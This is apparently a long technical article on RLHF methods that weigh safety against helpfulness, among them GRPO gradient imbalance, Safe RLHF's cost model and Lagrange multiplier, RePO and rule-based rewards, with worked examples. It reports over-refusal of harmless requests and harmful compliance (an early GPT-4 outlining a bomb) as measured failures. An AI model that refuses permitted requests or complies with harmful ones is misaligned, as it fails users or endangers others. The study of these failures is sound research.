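GRPO gives the answers in different groups advantages of comparable size, but this doesn't make the gradients comparable. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* provides the clearest evidence, because it used GRPO, with 16 answers per prompt, and still found differences of up to 15 and 33 times between tasks' squared gradients.

To check whether the model had more to learn on tasks with larger gradients, the team compared the average reward just before and after a given step. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture but one of the lowest gains in reward.

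When the team sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. The largest drop was for the 7-billion-parameter model on the three mathematics tasks, from 69.7% to 66.0%. Its accuracy on arithmetic improved slightly, but its accuracy on the hardest task fell from 41.4% to 34.2%. In the sixth comparison, a smaller model improved by about one point on the same three tasks. The team doesn't claim that this kind of sampling always lowers accuracy.

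They give a mathematical reason why larger gradients needn't mean larger gains. For a sufficiently regular objective, the squared gradient divided by the remaining possible improvement stays between two constants set by how sharply the objective curves. The gradient therefore has to shrink as training on a task approaches its best result. But each task has its own constants, so a nearly finished task can have a larger gradient than one with much left to gain.

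All these tasks had answers that a program could check, and none tested refusal. In the example, GRPO gives the safety prompts a 10% share if all log-probability gradients are the same length. A factor of 15 in the squared length of the gradient is a factor of about 3.9 in its length. The safety prompts' share would be about 30% if their gradients were longer than the helpfulness prompts' by that factor, and about 3% if they were shorter by it. Differences in gradient length, which GRPO does not correct, could therefore matter as much as the reward gap that it removes.

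### Changing the gradients themselves

A program can also adjust the gradients after computing them. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, do this when they fine-tune a model that has already had safety training for a new task. At each step, the program computes one gradient for the task and one for refusing harmful requests. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, it picks one of the two at random and removes the part that directly opposes the other:

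g₁ − ((g₁·g₂) / |g₂|²) · g₂,

where g₁ is the gradient it changes and g₂ the one it keeps. It then adds the two together. In the team's measurements on a sentiment-classification task, the gradients conflicted in a large fraction of steps.

The method doesn't guarantee progress on both aims at every step. If the safety gradient has length 0.075, the helpfulness gradient has length 0.169, and the cosine between them is −0.5, simply adding them makes the model slightly worse on safety prompts. Correcting the helpfulness gradient improves the model on both kinds of prompt, but correcting the safety gradient makes it worse on safety prompts by about three times as much as no correction. The average over both choices is an improvement, so choosing at random works over many steps.

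Using this method in RLHF would mean computing separate gradients for safety and helpfulness prompts at every step. It would help mainly with borderline requests, where the two gradients are likely to conflict. When the gradients are at right angles, the method changes neither, so a safety gradient that has become very small stays small.

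## How does a separate cost model control the weight on safety?

Unlike rescaling rewards or adjusting gradients, Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) changes the weight on safety according to how safe the model's answers have become. Developers choose a limit on harm, and the training program raises the weight while the model exceeds that limit and lowers the weight once the model is within the limit.

### Separate judgments of help and harm

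Crowdworkers first label each answer safe or unsafe. They count an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech and financial crime. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so they don't have to decide which matters more.

The team trains an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They train a second network, the cost model, on the harm judgments. Its score C is higher for more harmful answers. For a pair in which answer a is more harmful than answer b, the loss is

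−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a · C(a)) − log σ(s_b · C(b)),

where s is 1 for an answer with the label "unsafe" and −1 for one with the label "safe". The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as comparisons with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0.

Rankings alone would leave an unknown constant in the costs for each prompt, so averaging costs across prompts would mean little. The safety labels largely fix these constants. The first cost model put 95.62% of test answers on the correct side of zero, and the next two put about 85% there. All three ranked only about 75% of pairs correctly.

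### From a limit to a weight

Ideally, no answer would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximize E[R] subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0.

The highest average cost allowed is −d, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

To enforce the limit, the program trains the model to maximize E[R] − λ·J_C, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ as it goes. The policy loss is

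(L_R − λ·L_C) / (1 + λ),

where L_R is the PPO loss for reward and L_C the same loss with cost in place of reward. The minus sign makes the model reduce cost. Reward advantages therefore get a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost advantages a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The two weights add up to 1, so a large λ doesn't make the whole update larger.

The program splits the KL penalty equally between reward and cost. Whatever the value of λ, the two halves add up to a penalty with coefficient β/2 after weighting. λ also doesn't affect the supervised loss that the team adds on Alpaca's ordinary instruction data.

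After each step, the program updates λ with

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

where α is a learning rate and J_C comes from a moving average of recent costs. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive. Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.01 and J_C = 5, so the average cost is 5 points over the limit. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.05, and λ becomes about 1.05. The weight on cost goes from 50% to 1.05/2.05, or about 51%.

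Because the step is proportional to λ, λ changes slowly when it is small. If J_C stayed at 5, λ would take about 180 updates to go from 0.1 to 1, which raises the weight on cost from 9% to 50%. It would then take only about 20 more to reach 10, a weight of 91%. If a model stayed within the limit for a long time and then became harmful, the weight on cost would be slow to rise.

### Why the weight is not a gradient share

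The weight on cost multiplies the cost advantages on every prompt. How much a prompt contributes to the gradient also depends on the gaps between its answers' scores and on how often the model gives each answer, so a weight of 50% on cost doesn't give safety prompts half of the gradient.

As before, 10% of the prompts in the batch are safety prompts, but the reward and cost models are now separate. On a safety prompt, complying gets 2 points more reward than refusing but also 6 points more cost. On a helpfulness prompt, the direct answer gets 0.75 points more reward than an evasive one and has the same cost, and the model gives the direct answer half the time. If λ is the weight on cost relative to reward, refusing scores (6λ − 2)/(1 + λ) higher overall than complying on a safety prompt, and the direct answer scores 0.75/(1 + λ) higher than the evasive one on a helpfulness prompt.

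| λ | Weight on cost | Safety share at 50% refusals | Safety share at 99% refusals | Safety prompts push toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 0.8% | complying |
| 0.33 | 25% | 0% | 0% | neither |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13% | 0.6% | refusing |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 2.3% | refusing |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 5.5% | refusing |
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 25% | refusing |

With λ = 1, the weight on cost stays at 50% as the model goes from refusing half of harmful requests to refusing 99% of them, but the safety share falls from 37% to about 2%. When λ is below a third, training on safety prompts teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, because the reward model now scores only helpfulness. Adding more safety prompts would then make the model less safe. Raising λ changes the overall gap, so it affects both where training would end and how fast it gets there.

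Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive how strongly λ can act. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses R − λC to choose among its answers, but the mathematics also covers a fully flexible policy trained to its best point for a given λ. For such a policy, their formulas imply that

change in average cost per unit of λ = −(average variance of cost within a prompt) / β.

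A variance is never negative, so raising λ never raises the average cost. But λ has little effect on prompts where the model nearly always gives the same answer. In the example, the variance of cost on a safety prompt is 9 when the model refuses half the time and 0.36 when it refuses 99% of the time.

They also describe λ as a shadow price, an economics term for how fast the best achievable result worsens as a limit is tightened. If λ = 2 at the optimum, lowering the permitted average cost by 0.1 reduces the best achievable objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) by about 0.2.

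### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote three to six answers per prompt, and crowdworkers judged them. The team then trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning.

Harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% in an evaluation that used prompts written for the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming round.

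The team also compared the models in pairs and computed Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. When humans judged the pairs, the final model gained about 364 points over Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. When GPT-4 judged them, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

The model improved in stages rather than moving straight from complying to refusing. When researchers asked the first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, it declined but described suitable weapons anyway. The team regards such answers as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and more harmless.

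The team credits λ for the third round's gains in helpfulness. However, the prompts, the reward and cost models, and the reference model for the KL penalty also changed between rounds, so comparing rounds doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

Three other comparisons come closer to doing so, all using GPT-4 to judge how often each model beat Alpaca. In the first, the team ran ordinary RLHF on crowdworkers' overall preferences between the first round's answers. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This suggests that separating the judgments helps, though the comparison changes both the labels and the training method.

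The second comparison kept the separate models but fixed the weight, using R − ν·C as the reward with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

It isn't obvious why an adaptive weight should do better than a fixed one. With fixed reward and cost models and a fully flexible policy, λ would settle at some value, and a run that used this value from the start would reach the same policy. An adaptive λ should therefore only match the best fixed weight. Perhaps the best fixed weight lay between the values the team tried, or the changing weight helped because training stopped before the model reached its best point.

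The KL penalty may also explain part of the difference. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed weights doesn't. With a fixed weight of 100, differences in cost count about 50 times as much relative to the KL penalty as they would in Safe RLHF with λ = 100. The two formulas match at a weight of 1, so this can't explain why Safe RLHF also did better than the run with that weight. Even if an adaptive weight only matched the best fixed one, the developer wouldn't have to train a separate model for each candidate weight.

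The third comparison used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less than with the full cost model. A classifier learns whether an answer is safe or harmful, but may give similar scores to two harmful answers even when one is much worse. The model being trained would then get little signal for making its answers less harmful until they became safe. Conversely, without the safe and unsafe labels, the cost would have no meaningful zero for updating λ, and the method would reduce to a fixed weight.

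These results come from a small 2023 model in single-turn conversations. GPT-4 and human judges largely agreed about the three main models, but GPT-4 was the only judge in the published comparisons with the alternatives. Separate reward and cost models may also help less as the models get larger, since Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together.

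### One number for every prompt

The program applies the same λ to every prompt. In the example, refusing scores higher than complying when λ is above 2/6, the helpfulness gap divided by the cost gap. Another harmful request might have a helpfulness gap of 4 and a cost gap of 2. Refusing that request would score higher only when λ is above 2. With λ = 1, training would favor refusing the first request and complying with the second. A developer who wanted the model to refuse both would have to tighten the limit for all prompts.

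The same λ applies to harmless requests. Crowdworkers rank two answers by harmlessness even when both are safe, so the cost model learns to give safe answers different costs. Suppose two answers about eliminating jobs at a company are both safe, but the clear one has a cost of −4 and the vague one has a cost of −5. If the clear answer is more helpful by 0.75 points, training favors the vague one once λ exceeds 0.75. Harmful requests that keep the average cost high can therefore make the model more evasive on harmless ones.

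Harmless prompts also affect λ. If 90% of the prompts are harmless and their answers have an average cost of −3, the average over all prompts stays below a limit of zero as long as the answers to the other 10% have an average cost below 27. Training could therefore keep lowering λ even if the model complied with every harmful request. If the limit were −3, the answers to harmful requests would also have to average −3 or less.

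### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem safety compensation. In the paper's example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model is within the limit, but the second answer is still harmful. The model could lower the average further by making its safe answers more cautious, without changing the harmful one.

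Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0). Safe answers then count as 0 and can't offset anything. In each batch, the program trains on safe answers using only the helpfulness advantage, and on unsafe ones using the combination of reward and cost from Safe RLHF. It updates λ with

λ ← λ + α · (average of max(C, 0)),

up to a fixed maximum. Under this rule, λ can rise but never fall. However, λ no longer acts on safe answers, so a high value doesn't make the model prefer the vague answer about eliminating jobs.

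In one experiment, the team began with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Limiting average cost did not make the model any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. The team also compared the methods on two starting models. GPT-4 judged answers to a partly different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable.

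| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers with C ≤ 0 | Answers safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | supervised only | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

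The Safe RLHF model based on Llama had an average cost almost 7 points below zero, yet 23% of its answers had costs above zero. RePO also raised helpfulness rewards slightly above those of the starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered them. But RePO reached a lower average cost in both cases, so part of its advantage might disappear if Safe RLHF had a stricter limit. The team measured cost with the same cost model it had used in training, so GPT-4's judgments are more independent evidence.

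RePO may work less well for a model that rarely refuses. It computes an unsafe answer's cost advantage by comparing the answer's cost with the model's usual cost on that prompt. If the model nearly always complies, the cost of complying is close to the usual cost, so complying gets almost no penalty, while a refusal still gets a low helpfulness reward. In the example with gaps of 2 and 6, and with accurate estimates of the usual reward and cost, RePO with λ = 1 makes refusals rarer whenever the model refuses less than half the time. Below a refusal rate of 25%, even a very large λ can't reverse this. Both of Peng and colleagues' starting models gave safe answers more than 40% of the time, so this problem may have been rare in their experiments.

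### Does zero mark the right boundary?

RePO makes the boundary more important because an answer's training depends on which side of zero its cost falls on. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly et al., 2025) argues that Safe RLHF's cost model often puts answers on the wrong side. In one example, a user wants a fictional character to pick a lock, and the answer advises calling a locksmith. The cost model rated this answer unsafe, apparently because of the topic.

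They blame the rankings for the false alarms, but limited training data or alarming words in the text are more likely causes. Five answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that comparisons between safe answers could push the least safe of them above zero. However, the loss in Safe RLHF includes both answers' labels in every comparison, giving 20 label terms against ten ranking terms. When a safe answer has a cost of zero, its label term in each comparison pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5, and the ranking term pushes it up with a strength of at most 0.5 if the other answer has a lower cost. A cost model that could set every score freely would therefore never put a safe answer above zero, as long as the rankings agreed with the labels.

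It is also unclear how common they are. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 94 of the Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts safe, though human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. But Peng and colleagues, using a cost model released by the Safe RLHF team, found that 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers had a cost of zero or less. Different prompts could explain part of this gap, but it is so large that the two teams may also have applied the cost model differently.

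The same paper tested the models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. A high score means that a model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. The Safe RLHF model's answers scored 0.89 by human judgment but only 0.07 by the Safe RLHF cost model's ratings. So even if the cost model wrongly flagged many answers as harmful, the trained model still handled most of these prompts correctly.

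### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on 2,500 prompt–answer pairs labeled safe or unsafe, without rankings. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. A useful side effect is that very safe answers can't fall far below the limit, so they can offset few harmful ones. If the limit were 0.05 and the cost model were confident and correct, at most about 5% of the answers could be harmful.

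They also replaced the changing λ with a fixed one and trained the model to maximize

E[R] − λ · max(J_C, 0).

The maximum applies to the average cost, whereas RePO limits the cost of each answer. Pandit and colleagues say their method enforces safety only on average, and warn that limiting the cost of every possible answer would make training brittle.

They prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. When rewards lie between 0 and R_max, this follows because exceeding the limit by ε incurs a penalty of λ·ε, and no policy can gain more than R_max in reward to make up for it. With rewards of up to 10 and an excess of at most 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. They chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the theorem may guarantee little about the models they trained.

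The penalty applies with the full weight λ when the average cost is above the limit. Otherwise, cost has no effect on the update. If the model stayed near the limit, the penalty would turn on and off, which over many steps would act like a smaller constant weight. For example, a fixed λ of 10 that applied in a tenth of the steps would have roughly the same effect as a λ of 1 that applied in every step.

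People compared the resulting model's answers with those of Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, some of them adversarial. Counting ties as half, the new model won 59% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The team had changed both the cost model and the penalty, so it isn't clear which change was responsible for the improvement. The result contrasts with Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier alone worked poorly as a cost model. The two teams used different training data, and the newer cost model started from a stronger language model.

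### Meeting the limit with high confidence

Even a limit on average cost is hard to verify, because the program only sees a sample of prompts and answers. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set part of the prompts aside for a test after training. The model passes only if

average cost + t · s/√m ≤ limit,

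where m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t depends on the confidence required. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all. With 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90% confidence, the average has to be about 0.2 below the limit.

To make passing likely, the program adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost during training. This penalizes answers whose costs are far from the average in either direction, which might slightly reduce the incentive to offset harmful answers with very safe ones. But the final guarantee covers only the average cost, and it holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

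The team ran the new method 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, allowing a 10% chance of returning a model that exceeds the limit. None of the 30 models exceeded it, which would have happened about 4% of the time if the true failure rate had been 10%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model once with the new method and once with Safe RLHF at each of five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). The new method met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to Safe RLHF's for helpfulness (55% to 30%, with the rest tied) and for harmlessness (46% to 29%).

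However, the team trained the cost model only on rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels. Rankings don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so an average cost below zero doesn't necessarily mean that the answers are mostly safe. The statistical guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, and only the labels would have tied those scores to what people consider unsafe.

### Will λ settle down?

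The program changes λ and the model at the same time, so each could keep shifting in response to the other without settling. Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that Safe RLHF came with no guarantee about how fast it converges. They propose two algorithms that, like Safe RLHF, alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, and prove that both converge to the best policy within the limit, at rates polynomial in the number of training steps, the length of the conversations and the number of human judgments.

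Their algorithms use human judgments directly, without training a reward or cost model. People compare pairs of conversations for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether single conversations are harmful. Updating λ requires these judgments of single conversations, for the same reason that Safe RLHF needs its safe and unsafe labels.

The proofs assume that some policy keeps its average cost strictly below the limit. This assumption also gives an upper bound on the best λ, which is the reward lost by switching from the best policy to this safer one, divided by how far the safer policy's average cost is below the limit. If refusing everything lowered the average reward by 2 points and put the average cost 4 points below the limit, the best λ would be at most 0.5. A developer could use this bound to cap λ during training.

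The results apply to policies with a separate parameter for every action in every situation, so training on one prompt never changes the answer to another. A language model shares its weights across prompts, so the proofs don't apply to it directly. The safety limit is also an average, so a policy could converge as proved and still give harmful answers that its safest ones offset.

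## How do rule-based rewards control the weight on safety?

Safe RLHF applies one changing weight, λ, to every prompt in the batch. A rule-based reward (RBR) adds or subtracts points only for answers to chosen prompts, not ordinary requests. On those chosen prompts, developers can themselves set the reward gap between refusing and complying, and between a polite refusal and a judgmental one.

### The version in GPT-4

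OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier form of the method. After ordinary RLHF, an early version of GPT-4 outlined how to build a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI attributed such mistakes to instructions that left labelers unsure which responses to prefer.

OpenAI wrote multiple-choice rubrics and had GPT-4 pick the option that fitted each answer. The options were a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, and a safe answer that wasn't a refusal. The training program gave extra reward for refusing prompts known to ask for harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. OpenAI chose the size of this reward to outweigh unwanted preferences in the ordinary reward model, and also rewrote some of the comparisons that conflicted with the rubrics.

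OpenAI took two other steps to deal with problems that the reward alone couldn't solve. It had its models rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that were otherwise as similar as possible, and used the rubrics to discourage refusals of the harmless versions. It also added example refusals to the supervised fine-tuning data, so that reinforcement learning would have refusals to reinforce.

GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests 29% more often. The two models were trained differently, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

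### From one rubric to many questions

Mu and colleagues broke the rubrics into 21 propositions, each either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticizes the user's request or values" and "contains disallowed content". They did this because they had noticed that language models judge a single specific point more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy.

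Which propositions are desirable depends on the prompt. An automatic labeler gave each prompt one of three response types:

- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added. It suits requests for malware, for example.
- A soft refusal acknowledges the user's emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help, but declines to give instructions. It suits requests about methods of self-harm.
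- Compliance is a full answer. It suits ordinary requests and many borderline ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text or to write a story in which a character dies by suicide.

The training set had 2,537 prompts of the first type, 479 of the second and 2,855 of the third. For each type, the rules sort answers into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. A refusal that cites a usage policy is acceptable but not ideal on a hard-refusal prompt, and any refusal is a bad answer on a compliance prompt.

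The grader is a language model that stays fixed during training. It reads the prompt and the answer, then responds "yes" or "no" to each proposition. The program uses the probabilities of those two words rather than the word itself, so a doubtful case can score 0.6. It multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each class. The grader had been trained only to be helpful, because the team found that such a model labeled disallowed content more precisely.

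The total reward for an answer is

R_tot = R_rm + Σ w_i · φ_i,

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, φ_i is the grader's probability for proposition or class i, and w_i is the weight on it. Each response type has its own list of between 18 and 23 such features. A deduction for complying with a request for malware therefore has no effect on the reward for answering a question about baseball, whereas a rise in λ affects both.

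This separation depends on the accuracy of the labels that assign the response types. Based on how often people rejected those labels, the RBR went against people's judgment by rewarding a firm refusal on about 250 prompts and compliance on about 430.

### How the weights get their size

The team fitted the weights on model-written sets of four answers, like the ones on which the helpful-only reward model had failed to separate refusals from disallowed content. Fitting requires knowing the correct order of the answers, which the rules determine, so nobody has to rank them.

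The program then looks for weights that minimize the average of

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better))

over all pairs in which one answer should rank above the other. This is a hinge loss with a margin of 1. It falls as the better answer's lead grows, reaches zero when the lead is 1 point, and stays there. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it has nothing to gain from a wider gap, even on pairs where the same answer always wins.

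The team also used weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero, and set it as high as they could without increasing ranking errors on held-out answers. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that they did this because the RBR should enforce the safety preferences but change the final reward no more than needed, so that the reward model can still guide things like writing style.

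For example, suppose a user asks how to make a bomb, and only two propositions matter.

| Answer | R_rm | Judgmental | Disallowed | R_tot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Bomb instructions | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

The reward model ranks these answers in exactly the wrong order. The judgmental refusal has to drop from 0.8 to −0.5 for the short refusal to lead it by 1 point, so its proposition needs a weight of −1.3. The instructions have to score at least 1 point below the judgmental refusal, and a weight of −3 achieves this by lowering their score from 1.5 to −1.5. With these weights, every pair has a loss of zero, and the short refusal leads the instructions by 2 points instead of trailing them by 1.

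If the reward model had already scored the instructions at −2, the proposition about disallowed content would have needed no weight, because the weights are fitted to correct the reward model's errors.

It can do this only on average, because the weights are the same for every prompt of a given response type. On another request, the reward model might score the harmful instructions 3 points above the short refusal, and a deduction of 3 would only produce a tie. The deduction can also be too small when the grader is uncertain. If the grader gives a probability of only 0.8 that the instructions are disallowed, the deduction shrinks from 3 points to 2.4.

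There are so few weights that about 300 prompts per response type were enough to fit them well, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Before any reinforcement learning, the team could also check whether the total reward ranked held-out answers correctly. With the best grader, the reward was higher for a faulty answer than for the ideal one in 0.3% of comparisons on hard-refusal prompts, 0.5% on soft-refusal prompts and 1.5% on compliance prompts.

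### A margin is not a share

The hinge loss uses a margin of 1 in the reward model's own units, so it sets how far apart the scores for answers to a safety prompt should be without regard to the gaps on helpfulness prompts. In the batch with 10% safety prompts, suppose the fit produces a gap of exactly 2 between refusing and complying, the gap on helpfulness prompts is still 0.75, and the model gives the better answer half the time on both kinds of prompt. Safety prompts then supply 23% of the gradient. If the developers trained the reward model for longer and the gap on helpfulness prompts doubled to 1.5, the fit would still aim for a gap of 2 on safety prompts, and their share would fall to 13%.

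The fitted weights also don't change during reinforcement learning, so they do nothing to counter saturation.

### The main comparison

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4 but trained on a much reduced mix of data. The first was trained only for helpfulness. The second was also trained on the human safety data, corrected so that it no longer led the model to refuse everything. The third was trained with the helpful-only reward model plus the RBR. Reinforcement learning for the second and third models used the same safety-related prompts, each appearing once.

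Researchers on the team then judged the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They classed 283 of the 353 prompts as harmless and 70 as requiring a hard refusal. The team also ran automatic tests on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and on 198 harmless prompts from XSTest.

| Training | No unsafe content, human evaluation | No over-refusal, human evaluation | No unsafe content, WildChat | No over-refusal, XSTest |
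|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 69–86% | 99.5–100% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 98.8–99.8% | 95.5% |
| RBR | 97.27% | 97.01% | 95.2–96.0% | 99.5% |

The ranges cover three automatic judges for WildChat and two for XSTest. The RBR model was much safer than the helpful-only model and almost as likely to answer. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the model trained with human safety data refused, while the RBR model explained it. The three models scored about the same on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

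The first column makes the helpful-only model look safer than it is. The published standard errors suggest that the percentage is out of nearly all the prompts, most of which were harmless. If so, 6.36% is roughly 22 answers. If they were all replies to the 70 harmful prompts, the model failed on almost a third of those prompts, close to the 31% that the strictest judge found on WildChat.

The model with human safety data also over-refused far more often in the human evaluation (15.3%) than on XSTest (4.5%), although the human evaluation included the XSTest prompts. If it refused XSTest prompts at about the same rate in both, it refused around 40% of the other harmless prompts, which were real user requests that a moderation filter had flagged as unsafe. The same calculation gives around 9% for the RBR model. XSTest may therefore understate how often models refuse harmless requests from real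 users.

Mu and colleagues summarize the human evaluation with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The RBR model scores 97.1, the helpful-only model 95.8 and the model with human safety data 91.7. The score weights a percentage point of unsafe content and one of over-refusal about equally, so the helpful-only model comes second even though it often helps with harmful requests. The RBR model was 2.7 points lower on safety than the model with human safety data and 12.3 points higher on usefulness. A developer who considered a point of unsafe content more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal would still prefer the model with human safety data.

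The incorrect labels may explain some of this difference in safety. If the RBR rewarded compliance on about 430 prompts that people thought the model should refuse, a few unsafe answers would be expected. The comparison also depends on one set of human ratings, and a better-balanced set might have caused less over-refusal.

### Changing the size of the reward

The remaining experiments used the automatic safety tests and a smaller model, trained with about 0.5% as much computation. The paper's appendix gives the exact results, but the headings of the two safety columns appear to be swapped. According to the main text, adding the RBR to the reward model with human safety data reduced over-refusal by 16%. The matching rise in the appendix, from 75.3% to 91.7%, is in the column labeled as safety. The main text's remarks on most of the other runs also fit only if the headings are swapped, so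 the table below swaps them.

| Training of the smaller model | No unsafe content | No over-refusal | Ideal style on hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| RBR, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| RBR, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| RBR, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| RBR added to human safety data | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
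| RBR without the reward model on safety-related prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

For the hand-set version, the team gave 1 point to ideal answers and ⅓ to acceptable answers with stylistic flaws. Unacceptable and illogical answers got −⅓, and disallowed answers got −1. In a second run, the team multiplied all of these scores by ten.

Multiplying the reward by ten had a surprisingly small effect on whether the model refused. Unsafe content fell from 3.8% to 1.4%, and over-refusal rose from 9.7% to 12.3%, though that rise could be due to chance. One reason may be that the increase applied to both compliance and refusal prompts, which gave them more influence relative to ordinary requests but didn't shift the balance between them.

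That balance already favored caution. With the hand-set weights, a perfect refusal of a harmful request scores 2 points above a disallowed answer, while a full answer to a harmless request scores only 1.33 above a refusal. Fitted weights don't have to follow this pattern, and they led to less over-refusal. The difference was clear in the comparison with the run at ten times the size. Fitted weights can also use the grader's judgment of whether an answer states an inability to comply. The hand-set version uses only the five classes, which on compliance prompts depend on whether the answer is complete and accurate. The grader judged this less reliably than anything else (83% against 98%).

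Reward size had a much larger effect on how the model refused. With the hand-set weights, only 2.9% of its responses to hard-refusal prompts had the ideal style, compared with 67.5% after the multiplication. The helpful-only reward model probably scores longer, chattier refusals much higher. Another run supports this explanation. After the team fine-tuned a model on ideal answers, 56.2% of its responses to hard-refusal prompts had the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with only the helpful-only reward then reduced that figure to 0.0%.

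Suppose the reward model scores a refusal that cites a usage policy 1 point above a plain refusal. The hand-set weights give the plain refusal a 0.67-point advantage, so the policy-citing refusal still scores 0.33 higher in total. Multiplying the weights by ten raises that advantage to 6.67 points, and the plain refusal then scores 5.67 higher. Adding more prompts could not have reversed the ranking, because as long as the policy-citing refusal has the higher total reward, each additional prompt pushes the model further toward the wrong style.

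### Changing the number of prompts

Mu and colleagues also varied how many prompts of each kind the model trained on, without changing the fitted weights. Training on more of the safety-related prompts made the model safer but slightly increased over-refusal. Refusal style improved most. The rise in over-refusal was probably small because the safety-related prompts included some the model should comply with as well as some it should refuse.

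Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal, as expected if their gradients conflict. The main runs used equal numbers of each, based on human labels.

Soft refusals improved without such a trade-off. According to the paper, the model was initially poor at their style, and the default mixture had only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as compliance prompts. Adding enough soft-refusal prompts to roughly match the number of compliance prompts improved the style and didn't harm the other safety results. Presumably the reward already ranked the answers correctly, and the model had trained on too few soft-refusal prompts.

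At any one moment, doubling the reward gap on safety prompts has the same effect on their gradient share as doubling their number. The two controls differ in what else they do:

- A wider gap also moves the endpoint of training, which more prompts don't do for a fully flexible model.
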